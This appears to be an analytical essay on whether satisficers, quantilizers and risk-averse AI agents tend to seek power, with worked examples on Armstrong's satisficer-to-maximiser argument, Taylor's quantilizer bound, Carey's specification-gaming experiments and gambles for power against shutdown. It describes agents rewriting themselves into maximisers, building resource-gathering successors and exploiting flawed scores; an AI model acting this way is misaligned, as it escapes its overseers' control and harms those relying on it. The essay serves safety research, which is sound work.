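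Armstrong argues that expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser in charge as with a satisficer, unless other agents punish an agent for being a maximiser. This is because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer with a plan that would reach its target could therefore also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to carry out the plan. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is easier. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless designers manage to rule out every variant of this move.

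The comparison shows only that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, not that it wants to become one. One reader of the post asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its target would bother to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would be enough to meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not be, and that an agent that always found staying the same good enough would never get anything done.

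Armstrong returned to the point in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). If a maximiser chooses policy p over policy q, then p has the higher expected utility, so p passes any threshold that q passes. A maximiser's choices are therefore always permissible to a satisficer, but the reverse isn't true. As a result, an indifferent satisficer may become a maximiser, while a maximiser will normally have no reason to change back. His *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) adds that a satisficer can design a successor that isn't a satisficer.

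Armstrong argues that a satisficer is likely to rewrite itself, not just that it would find rewriting acceptable, and this relies on the claim that rewriting is easy. If a satisficer picks at random among acceptable options, ease is irrelevant, and the chance of rewriting is the share of acceptable options that involve it. If it searches as Simon describes, ease matters when it considers simple plans before complicated ones, because it may find rewriting early and stop there. If it starts by considering its present way of working, and that is good enough, it never considers a rewrite. The order of search thus affects both whether a satisficer gains power and whether it remains a satisficer. By 2015 Armstrong thought the main problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined, since a target alone doesn't determine which of the acceptable actions an agent takes.

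In some situations, though, a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong added a reader's example of this to his 2011 post. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected winnings are 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10, which would raise her expected winnings to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she reaches her target only by rewriting herself.

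The example depends on Sally's choosing one move at a time. Another reader pointed out that an agent that chose a whole strategy at the start could adopt the strategy of refusing the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would behave like a maximiser anyway in many situations. But Sally is a special case, because her target of 9 is the highest expected number of paperclips that any strategy can give her. Only the best strategy is good enough for her, just as only the best outcome was good enough for Pac-Man at t = 7. With a target of 8.5, she could accept the 9 paperclips and remain a satisficer. Armstrong's point is therefore strongest when the target is close to the best the agent can do.

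Other replies question Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. His satisficer has a target for expected utility, so it would accept a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, an expected 10, even though it would almost certainly make none. One reader thought it more natural to cap the number of paperclips that count towards utility at 9. That agent would turn down the gamble and simply make 9. Armstrong replied that this is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was about words. Both agents could arguably be called satisficers, but only the one with a target for expected utility fits Turner and Tadepalli's definition.

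Preventing a satisficer from editing its own code would not remove the problem either. As readers pointed out, it could build a separate maximiser to gather resources for it, and the maximiser might keep gathering them after the satisficer had reached its target. However, trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail, so a satisficer could do better by making modest demands that others are likely to grant. Whether it did so would depend on the size of its target and on how it chose between modest and ambitious plans that both reached it.

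Armstrong proposes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which restricts expected utility to a range, as an agent that doesn't turn into a maximiser, at least not directly. A maximiser might push expected utility above the range, so turning into one is no longer automatically acceptable. He says the design isn't directly useful for anything. The online introduction *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a related kind of goal, making the expectation of some variable equal a target value instead of pushing it past a threshold.

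An upper limit of this kind doesn't by itself exempt an agent from the power-seeking theorem. A rule that picks uniformly at random among the lotteries with expected utility between 3 and 7, or exactly 5, still depends only on expected utilities. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, the rule always picks the one worth 5. That outcome is the status quo in two of the six ways to assign these values, and it requires power in the other four.

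## Do quantilizers tend to seek power?

Whether a quantilizer tends to seek power depends mostly on its base distribution, a set of probabilities over options, such as how often a human would take each one. The quantilizer draws at random from the best fraction q of that distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an agent that favours ordinary plans. A satisficer has no such preference and treats everyday plans and untried plans alike, as long as they reach its threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximiser.

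### Taylor's bound

To choose, a quantilizer does the following:

1. It ranks its options by expected utility, from best to worst.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. It drops everything further down and divides the remaining base probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1.

If an option straddles the cut-off, the agent counts only as much of that option's base probability as is needed to reach q. At q = 1, the agent follows the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it behaves like a maximiser that considers only options with nonzero base probability.

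The third step can multiply an option's probability by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the base probability of option a and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now suppose each option has a cost c(a) that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of following the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times that cost, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The agent doesn't need to know what the costs are, so the bound covers harms that its designers never thought of. Taylor also proved that no other rule that limits costs in this way achieves higher expected utility.

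We can apply the bound to power by setting the cost to 1 for options that gain power and 0 for the rest. The expected cost is then the probability of gaining power. If an option drawn from the base distribution gains power with probability p, the quantilizer gains power with probability at most p/q.

### Even and uneven base distributions

Turner and Tadepalli prove that their n-to-one result holds for quantilizers under the same conditions as before, but only if the base distribution also gives every lottery on the menu the same probability. If Pac-Man is a quantilizer with q = 0.5 and a base probability of 1/3 for each of death, the cherry and the apple, he picks the best outcome with probability (1/3)/0.5 = 2/3 and the second best with probability 1/3. He therefore favours death only when death is worth most, which happens in two of the six assignments, the same number as for a maximiser.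 Taylor's bound does not limit his probability of surviving, because survival has a base probability of 2/3 and dividing this by 0.5 gives more than 1.

An uneven base distribution can reverse the result. The agent can again either keep the status quo or gain power to bring about X or Y, and the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The base probabilities are 0.98 for the status quo and 0.01 each for X and Y, and q is still 0.5.

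If the status quo is worth 10, it fills the entire best half, and the agent never gains power. If it is worth 5, one of X and Y is better, and the agent picks it with probability 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If it is worth 0, both X and Y are better, but the agent picks one of them with probability only 0.04 and keeps the status quo, the worst outcome, the other 96% of the time.

The table shows the chance of gaining power for this and other values of q.

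| q | Status quo worth 10 | Status quo worth 5 | Status quo worth 0 | Assignments that favour power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 |

All six assignments favour the status quo when q is above 0.04, twice the base probability of power. When q is below 0.02, the count is the same as for a maximiser.

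Turner conjectures that the power-seeking result extends to uneven base distributions that give the larger set of outcomes enough probability, but he doesn't say how much is enough. In this example, when X and Y have equal base probabilities and q is below 2/3, at least twice as many assignments favour power as favour the status quo if and only if the combined base probability of X and Y is greater than q.

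The reversal happens because swapping the outcomes' values does not swap their base probabilities. Suppose the status quo is worth 10 and X is worth 5, so that at q = 0.5 the quantilizer keeps the status quo for certain. If we swap the two values, a rule that is invariant under relabelling would choose X for certain, but the quantilizer chooses X with probability 0.02. Under a uniform base distribution, the swap leaves the base probabilities unchanged, so the theorem holds.

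The quantilizer is therefore not retargetable towards power. The satisficer that keeps a good enough status quo has a similar bias, but it is certain to gain power in some assignments, whereas the quantilizer gains power only 4% of the time in the worst case.

### Random outcomes, random actions and human actions

Turner and Tadepalli spread the base distribution evenly over the outcomes an agent can bring about. Spreading it evenly over actions gives a very different agent, since random button presses seldom keep Pac-Man alive. Suppose he must make ten correct moves in a row to escape the ghosts, each time choosing among four directions. Only one of the 4^10 possible sequences, about a million, keeps him alive. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and random button presses as its base distribution therefore survives at most about once in ten thousand games, whatever its utility function.

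Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, draw a similar contrast for more capable machines. A humanoid robot whose control network has random weights will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a reward function with random weights will do everything it can to reach outcomes that may look nothing like our world. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from pursuing a flawed objective with great competence. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A quantilizer is one way to impose such a limit.

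Human behaviour is a more useful base distribution than random button presses, because people often succeed at what they try and seldom try to seize control of everything. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer. Raising the death rate from some other illness would reduce cancer, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base distribution makes it very unlikely, even if its utility function scores it highly. The same applies to seizing resources and to handing decisions over to a maximiser, so Armstrong's argument that a satisficer would accept a maximiser in its place is weaker here. A quantilizer might rank that move highly, but would make it at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

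How often people take an action depends on what the action is, not only on its value under the agent's utility function. If we swapped the values of cooking dinner and staging a coup, people would still cook dinner far more often. A base distribution taken from human behaviour is therefore not invariant under relabelling.

### Imitation and habit

At q = 1 the ranking by utility has no effect, and the quantilizer purely imitates. As with imitation learning, changing the values of outcomes cannot retarget it.

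However, changing the demonstrations can retarget an imitator. The base probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have three distinct arrangements over the status quo, X and Y, and two of these put 0.98 on an outcome that requires power. If we treat the base distribution as the parameter, Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem applies, and most arrangements lead the imitator to gain power. This count is less worrying than the one over utility functions, because designers can check the demonstrations to see which arrangement they have, but an imitator still can't be safer than the people it copies.

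An agent's own past can also make it favour familiar options. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses actions and has a target reward. It scores each action by multiplying the share of past trials in which it chose that action by how far the action is above or below the target. Among actions that beat the target by similar amounts, the agent prefers the one it has tried most. If every action falls short, the most familiar ones tend to score lowest, so it tries others. When the target is too high to reach, it never settles on one. A quantilizer doesn't have this problem, because it has no target to miss and stays close to the base distribution even when every ordinary option is bad.

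*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes another agent with a target, which tries to keep the expected totals of several measures within a chosen range. This agent avoids maximisation in more situations than a satisficer does, and its algorithm doesn't include quantilization as a special case. Its target applies to results, whereas Taylor's bound limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour.

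### The cost of a high q

A quantilizer gives up performance for safety. In the example with the status quo, suppose the status quo is worth 0. At q = 0.5, the agent's expected utility is 0.02 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.3, against 10 for a maximiser. Lowering q to 0.1 raises expected utility to 1.5, but also raises the chance of gaining power to 20%. If a task requires an unusual amount of power, a quantilizer that is safe in this sense will nearly always fail at it.

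When the utility function is flawed, a moderate q can give better results than either extreme. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can produce three outputs and is trained on a score that combines an output's true quality with something irrelevant.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
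| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximiser picks the third output, which is rare and the worst of the three. Copying the base distribution gives an average quality of 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks the third output 4% of the time and the first 96% of the time, for an average of 0.88. At q = 0.1 the average falls to 0.80, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer picks the third output every time.

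In this example, quality rises and then falls as q decreases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern in language models that select their outputs with a flawed score, and calls the turning point the "hacking threshold". It proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger.

Developers already use a close relative of quantilization, best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N outputs and a scoring system picks the best one. An output can be picked only if the model produces it at least once, so best-of-N picks any output at most N times as often as the model would produce it, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that when N is large, the picked outputs can differ substantially from the model's typical ones, and true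 quality then suffers. It proposes lowering the scores of atypical outputs instead of limiting N.

### Rare harms and repeated choices

Taylor's bound is relative to the harm expected under the base distribution. If that distribution matches human behavior, and people cause a disaster once in every 1,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one as often as once in every 10. It reaches this limit if the harmful actions all rank in the top 1%, which can happen because some harmful actions achieve a goal effectively.

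*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives an example that shows how much depends on the base distribution. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state of the world perfect, misjudging even one state can lead strong optimisation to produce the worst outcome. This shows that such an error is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it. They take their results as a reason to limit optimisation, for example with quantilizers.

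But a quantilizer that gives the four settings equal base probabilities and uses q = 0.5 would still cause the collision half the time. If its base distribution came from signallers who make this mistake once in 10,000 decisions, it would cause the collision at most once in 5,000.

Repeated choices also weaken the protection. In the example with the status quo, the chance of gaining power is at most 4% per choice at q = 0.5. An agent that faces this worst case 17 times, choosing independently each time, is slightly more likely than not to gain power at least once. Someone who followed the base distribution would do so 29% of the time. Any particular sequence of ten choices could become up to 2^10 (1,024) times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high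 or very low expected utility.

An agent could avoid this multiplication by choosing a whole policy once, so that the factor 1/q applies only once, to its behavior as a whole. It would then have to look for the best complete human performance and could not combine the best parts of many.

### Carey's experiments

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested this approach. Specification gaming means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want. Carey divides an agent's true performance into explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and implicit reward, which covers everything they left out. The agent has human demonstrations whose average implicit reward is at least −k.

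If the implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. The guarantee weakens if people's actions can also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the explicit reward ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions and causes a hidden harm of 100 every time. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximisation.

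Carey then compared the strategies in three simulated games, giving the agents a flawed score in each.

| Game | Score the agent received | True performance | Human runs | What the maximising agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Minus one point per time step | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Time and distance travelled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
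| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The maximising agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The imitators learned to copy all the human runs, and the quantilizers learned to copy only the highest-scoring ones. The study treated each run as one choice, so it avoided the problem of repeated choices.

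The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximising agents in all three games, but their results against imitation were mixed. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is too strong if imitation counts as a baseline.

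Video Pinball was also the only game in which the theory guaranteed anything. Carey notes that practice may depart from theory because the quantilizers had only a sample of human behaviour and learned to copy it imperfectly. The games also provide little direct evidence about power-seeking, since they test whether an agent exploits a bad score and none lets it gain control over resources or people.

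### Where the base distribution comes from

Carey had recordings of people playing the same games, but no such recordings exist for a task that no human has done. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from an appropriately conditioned generative model, which is a model that learns to produce new examples like its training data. The base distribution would then reflect whatever the model had learned about how people act, including when they want power.

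One of the proposers of risk-averse AI, replying to a reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

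## Do the theorems cover agents that dislike risk?

The theorems cover agents that dislike risk as long as the agents are choosing between options with the same risk. They give no guarantee about a choice between a safe outcome and a gamble for power, where a dislike of risk matters most.

### Concave utility

Suppose Pac-Man maximises the expected square root of his values. If death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the square roots are about 3.16, 2.24 and 0. Taking square roots keeps the values in the same order, so he picks the same sure outcome as before in each of the six assignments, and he still chooses to survive in four of them. The same is true of any strictly increasing function, concave or not.

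Taking the square root of an agent's utilities can change its choices among lotteries, but the theorem still applies. The agent still maximises expected utility, using the transformed function, and the theorem holds for the orbit of any utility function. Reassigning the values among the outcomes and then taking square roots gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order, so the square root maps the original function's orbit one-to-one onto the transformed function's orbit.

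For example, suppose Pac-Man finds one fruit machine if he goes left and can choose between two if he goes right. Each machine gives one of two prizes with equal probability, and no prize is in more than one machine. The right side contains two copies of the left, so going right is better under at least twice as many assignments of values to prizes as going left. Let the six prizes be worth 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0 in some order. A risk-neutral agent always plays the machine with the 10, because that machine averages at least 5 and no other can average more than 4.5. An agent with square-root utility plays a different machine if the 10 shares a machine with the 0, which happens in a fifth of the assignments. Otherwise it also plays the machine with the 10. So the two agents sometimes make different choices, but each goes right in exactly two thirds of the assignments.

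### Rules that use the whole spread of values

Some rules express a dislike of risk without transforming utility. They look at how a lottery's values are spread, not only at their average.

- **Maximin** judges a lottery by its worst possible outcome.
- **Conditional value at risk** averages the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 75%.
- **Risk-weighted expected utility**, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defended in 2013, is close to a model that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. It starts from the worst value and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much.

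If the possible values from worst to best are u₁ to uₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

This is ordinary expected utility when r(P) = P. When r(P) = P², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

The table shows the sure value that each rule treats as equal to a coin flip.

| Rule | Flip between 10 and 0 | Flip between 10 and 5 |
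|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 7.5 |
| Expected square root | 2.5 | 7.29 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 75% | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Risk-weighted, r(P) = P² | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Maximin | 0 | 5 |

The last three rules fall outside Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which covers only rules that depend on the number of options and their expected utilities. A guaranteed utility of 5 and a coin flip between 10 and 0 have the same expected utility, but a maximin agent strictly prefers the guaranteed 5.

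Omohundro would expect a self-improving system to abandon decision rules that violate expected utility so that others can't exploit it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the related argument that optimisation would eliminate agents that use such rules, although he assumes expected utility in his proofs.

### Why relabelling still works

The proof of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also works for other rules that are invariant under relabelling. These include maximin, conditional value at risk and risk-weighted expected utility, as is easy to check, though Turner and Tadepalli don't apply the proof to them. The conditions on copies, the menu and the allowed utility functions stay the same, because they don't depend on the agent's attitude to risk.

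The three rules are invariant because each depends only on a lottery's possible values and their probabilities, which don't change when we swap outcomes together with their values. With the six prizes, a maximin agent plays the machine whose worse prize has the highest value, and it also goes right in two thirds of the assignments.

The same check applies to agents that don't always choose their top-scoring lottery, such as a satisficer that accepts any lottery whose worst outcome is good enough, or a Boltzmann chooser that scores lotteries by conditional value at risk.

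An agent that measures gains and losses relative to a particular outcome may not be invariant. Suppose an agent counts a loss from the status quo twice as heavily as an equal gain. The status quo is worth 5, and the agent must choose between Z, worth 4, and a coin flip between X, worth 10, and Y, worth 0. The flip scores 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5 and Z scores −2, so the agent takes Z. Now swap Y with the status quo, both in the lottery and in the utility function. The flip is still between outcomes worth 10 and 0, but the status quo is now worth 0, so the flip scores 5, Z scores 4, and the agent takes the flip. Its choice depends on which outcome is the status quo, as does the choice of the satisficer that keeps a good enough status quo.

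### Relabelling preferences

Turner's post *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* starts from preferences between lotteries rather than from a utility function. "VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that preferences obeying a few axioms amount to maximising the expectation of some utility function. One of these axioms, independence, requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both with the same chance of a third doesn't change your preference.

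Turner shows that relabelling the outcomes in coherent preferences relabels the matching utility function in the same way. So the share of the preferences' orbit that favours power equals the share of the utility function's orbit that does. This covers agents with concave utility, since their preferences between lotteries obey the coherence axioms. It doesn't cover a maximin agent, which violates those axioms because it prefers a sure 5 to a sure 4 but is indifferent when each is mixed with an even chance of 0.

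The n-to-one ratio doesn't depend on coherence, though Turner doesn't make this point. If an agent picks the top lottery in its ordering, relabelling the outcomes throughout the ordering changes its pick in the same way. The ratio therefore holds for the orbit of any ordering that has a top lottery on every menu, including the ordering of an agent that dislikes losses. But relabelling also changes the outcome from which the agent measures its losses, so the orbit includes agents that treat a quite different outcome as their status quo. If we hold that reference point fixed and reassign only the values, the guarantee can fail.

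The post also gives a limit that applies whatever the agent's attitude to risk. If an agent's utility depends on the complete history of its actions and observations, knowing that its preferences are coherent doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because generic utility functions of that kind have no tendency towards power.

### Gambles are not copies of sure outcomes

Suppose an agent can keep a safe outcome or gamble for power. The gamble succeeds with probability p, and the agent can then bring about any one of N success outcomes. Otherwise it gets a failure outcome, such as shutdown.

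As with certain death and the two fruit machines, no relabelling turns the safe outcome into a gamble. So if p is strictly between 0 and 1, the plans that involve the gamble contain no copy of the safe outcome, however large N is. The theorem therefore gives no ratio here for any agent, risk-neutral or not.

The theorem does apply to a choice between two gambles with the same p and the same failure outcome. If one leads to a single success outcome and the other to N different ones, the second contains N copies of the first, so at least N times as many assignments favour the second as the first. This holds for all the rules in the table, though perhaps trivially. If failure is the worst outcome, a maximin agent is indifferent between the gambles in every assignment, and the theorem doesn't count ties.

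Even at equal risk, the ratio depends on the gambles sharing a failure outcome. If each has its own, a relabelling that turns the smaller gamble into part of the larger one must also swap the failure outcomes, which changes the other plans in the larger gamble. Suppose p is 0.5 and the value of every outcome is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the larger gamble has very many success outcomes, the best one is worth almost 1. A risk-neutral agent then prefers the smaller gamble only if its success and failure outcomes together are worth more than 1 plus the value of the larger gamble's failure outcome. This happens one time in six, so the ratio never exceeds five to one, however many outcomes the larger gamble offers.

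### How many goals favour the gamble?

Tarsney writes that it would be most interesting to calculate how often an agent with random goals would seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. He leaves this to future research and mentions independent, uniform utilities as one possible assumption. A simple version, with one safe outcome, one failure outcome and very many success outcomes, can be calculated in a few lines.

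Let p be 0.5, s the value of the safe outcome and f the value of failure. The best success outcome is worth almost 1. Under each rule, the gamble is worth the same as some sure value c, and the agent gambles if s is below c. Since s is uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability c. The share of utility functions for which the agent gambles is therefore the average of c over all values of f.

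- For a risk-neutral agent, c = (1 + f)/2. The average of f is 1/2, so the share is 0.75.
- With square-root utility, c = ((1 + √f)/2)² = (1 + 2√f + f)/4. The average of √f is 2/3, so the share is (1 + 4/3 + 1/2)/4, or about 0.71.
- Under maximin, c = f, so the share is 0.5.

The result changes if we know that failure is the worst outcome. With so many outcomes, the worst is worth almost 0, so f is almost 0 and only s varies.

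| Rule | Failure could have any value | Failure is the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Square-root utility | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 75% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Risk-weighted, r(P) = P² | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Maximin | 0.5 | 0 |

Risk aversion makes little difference in the first column. For half of all utility functions, failure is better than the safe outcome, so the gamble can't turn out worse than playing safe and every sensible agent takes it. An agent that dislikes risk also never values a gamble above the average value of its outcomes, which means it gambles for at most 0.75 of utility functions. The share for any such agent is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75. If failure is the worst outcome, the range is from 0 to 0.5.

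The second column is probably closer to what people have in mind when they worry about an AI system that gambles for power, because they expect failure to lead to shutdown or retraining. But assuming that failure is the worst outcome violates the condition that every reassignment of values is allowed, and it relies on information about the agent's goals.

Adding success outcomes raises the share, but only up to a limit. The next table again allows failure to have any value.

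| Success outcomes | No risk (p = 1) | Risk-neutral, p = 0.5 | Square-root utility, p = 0.5 | Maximin, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

If gaining power carries no risk, an agent will prefer it under almost every goal once it offers enough options. If the attempt has an even chance of failing, a risk-neutral agent still prefers the safe outcome under at least a quarter of goals, however many options success would bring. More generally, if the attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of goals under which a risk-neutral agent seeks power approaches (1 + p)/2 as the number of options grows, or p if failure is the worst outcome.

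Unlike the orbit counts, these shares depend on the uniform distribution. In expected-utility theory, an agent's choices between gambles define its utilities, so an agent with unknown goals doesn't have risk aversion separate from its utility function. The square-root rows assume that outcomes have values on some independent scale, and that these values, not their square roots, are uniformly distributed. If the square roots were uniformly distributed, the agent would count as risk-neutral and its share would be 0.75. Amounts of money or other resources provide a natural independent scale, but values assigned to abstract outcomes don't.

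### Different kinds of power

Tarsney defines power by the set of lotteries that an agent can bring about. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is or risk an outcome it dislikes for a chance to reach a more powerful position, one that extends its set of lotteries in every direction. Tarsney shows that any expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will take the risk if it is small enough.

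An agent with concave utility will also accept a small enough risk of a disliked outcome to reach a better position, because the better position strictly improves its score and a tiny risk lowers that score by only a tiny amount. A similar argument applies to conditional value at risk, and to risk-weighted utility when the risk function r is continuous and strictly increasing. It fails for maximin agents, which refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of an outcome worse than anything that could happen in their current position.

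When neither of two positions offers everything the other does, an agent's attitude to risk can decide which one it wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts what agents with random goals will choose. His proof compares a position where the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely, with a position where it can make any one outcome three times as probable as each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, because it finds nearly all outcomes excellent, prefers the first position so that it can rule out the bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please, because it finds nearly all outcomes poor, prefers the second so that it can make the good outcome more probable.

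Concave utility makes an agent easier to please, because it narrows the differences between good outcomes and widens those between bad ones. Suppose five outcomes are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in some order. The table gives the agent's expected utility in each position.

| Utility | Rule out the worst outcome | Boost the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.625 | 0.643 |
| Square root | 0.768 | 0.725 |

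Both positions treat all outcomes alike, so it doesn't matter which outcome gets which value. Under all 120 assignments, the risk-neutral agent chooses to boost the best outcome and the agent with square-root utility chooses to rule out the worst. The two positions involve different probabilities, so neither contains a copy of the other, and we can't tell by counting reassignments which one agents will tend to prefer.

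### A bias towards certainty

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reports a tendency that looks like risk aversion but isn't. His agent, Sia, maximises expected utility and has random desires. The values she assigns to possible worlds are independent, and each has a distribution that is symmetric around the same average.

Gallow proves that under these conditions, for any two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. The table's risk-neutral column matches this result when there is one success outcome, since comparing a single fixed gamble with a single safe outcome gives exactly 0.5. For the agent with square-root utility, the figure is 0.47 because the square root of a uniformly distributed value isn't symmetric around its average.

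With three or more acts, the odds can become uneven. If the values of the worlds are also normally distributed with the same spread, Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results. The measure is 1 for a sure outcome, about 0.71 for a coin flip and 0.1 for an equal chance of 100 outcomes. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to this measure. A gamble averages several values, so its expected utility is usually close to the middle, while a sure outcome is more often very good or very bad. A sure outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of several acts, and also the worst.

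The effect is small. If Sia chooses between one sure outcome and two coin flips, all with different possible results, she picks the sure outcome about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32% of the time. If the two gambles instead spread their probability thinly over many outcomes, the sure outcome's share rises toward one half but doesn't exceed it.

Gallow doesn't think this bias is relevant to the usual list of convergent means. Sia can't predict what she will choose after enhancing her own mind, so enhancement may leave more to chance. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded.

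His result on certainty also assumes what he calls a grand world, in which no two acts share a possible result. In the gamble for power, this means that each plan has its own failure outcome with its own random value, so the number of plans matters much more. With 100 plans, even a maximin agent gambles for 91% of utility functions, because at least one plan is likely to have both a good success outcome and a good failure outcome. When all the plans share one failure outcome, the figure is 50%. The assumption suits agents that care how they fail, but it fits shutdown poorly if being switched off is much the same after any plan.

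Gallow finds a separate bias towards acts that allow more choices later, and shows that it can lead Sia to risk her life. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she commits to a whole plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than not, because many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option.

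Here too, the result depends on how Sia regards death and risk. Suppose death is a single outcome worth 0, stopping after each number of rounds has its own value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the number of rounds is unlimited. A risk-neutral agent that commits to the best plan then plays at least one round for about 55% of utility functions. With square-root utility, it plays for about 41%, and a maximin agent never plays.

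## When does a risk-averse agent refuse a gamble for power?

A risk-averse agent refuses a gamble for power if the gamble would give it less power on average than it could get safely. It accepts if even failure would leave it as well off as refusing. Otherwise, its choice depends on how quickly extra resources lose value for it. Power here means control over resources such as money or computing power, and the agent's utility u depends only on the amount w of resources it controls.

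Assume also that u is increasing, so the agent always prefers more to less. This builds in one part of instrumental convergence, that resources would help with whatever the agent wants, but leaves open whether they are worth a risk.

### Why counting reassignments no longer works

Suppose an agent has square-root utility, so $0, $40 and $100 have utilities of 0, 6.3 and 10. Only one of the six ways to assign these utilities to the three sums gives larger sums higher utility. Swapping the utilities of $0 and $100, for example, gives an agent that would rather have nothing than $100.

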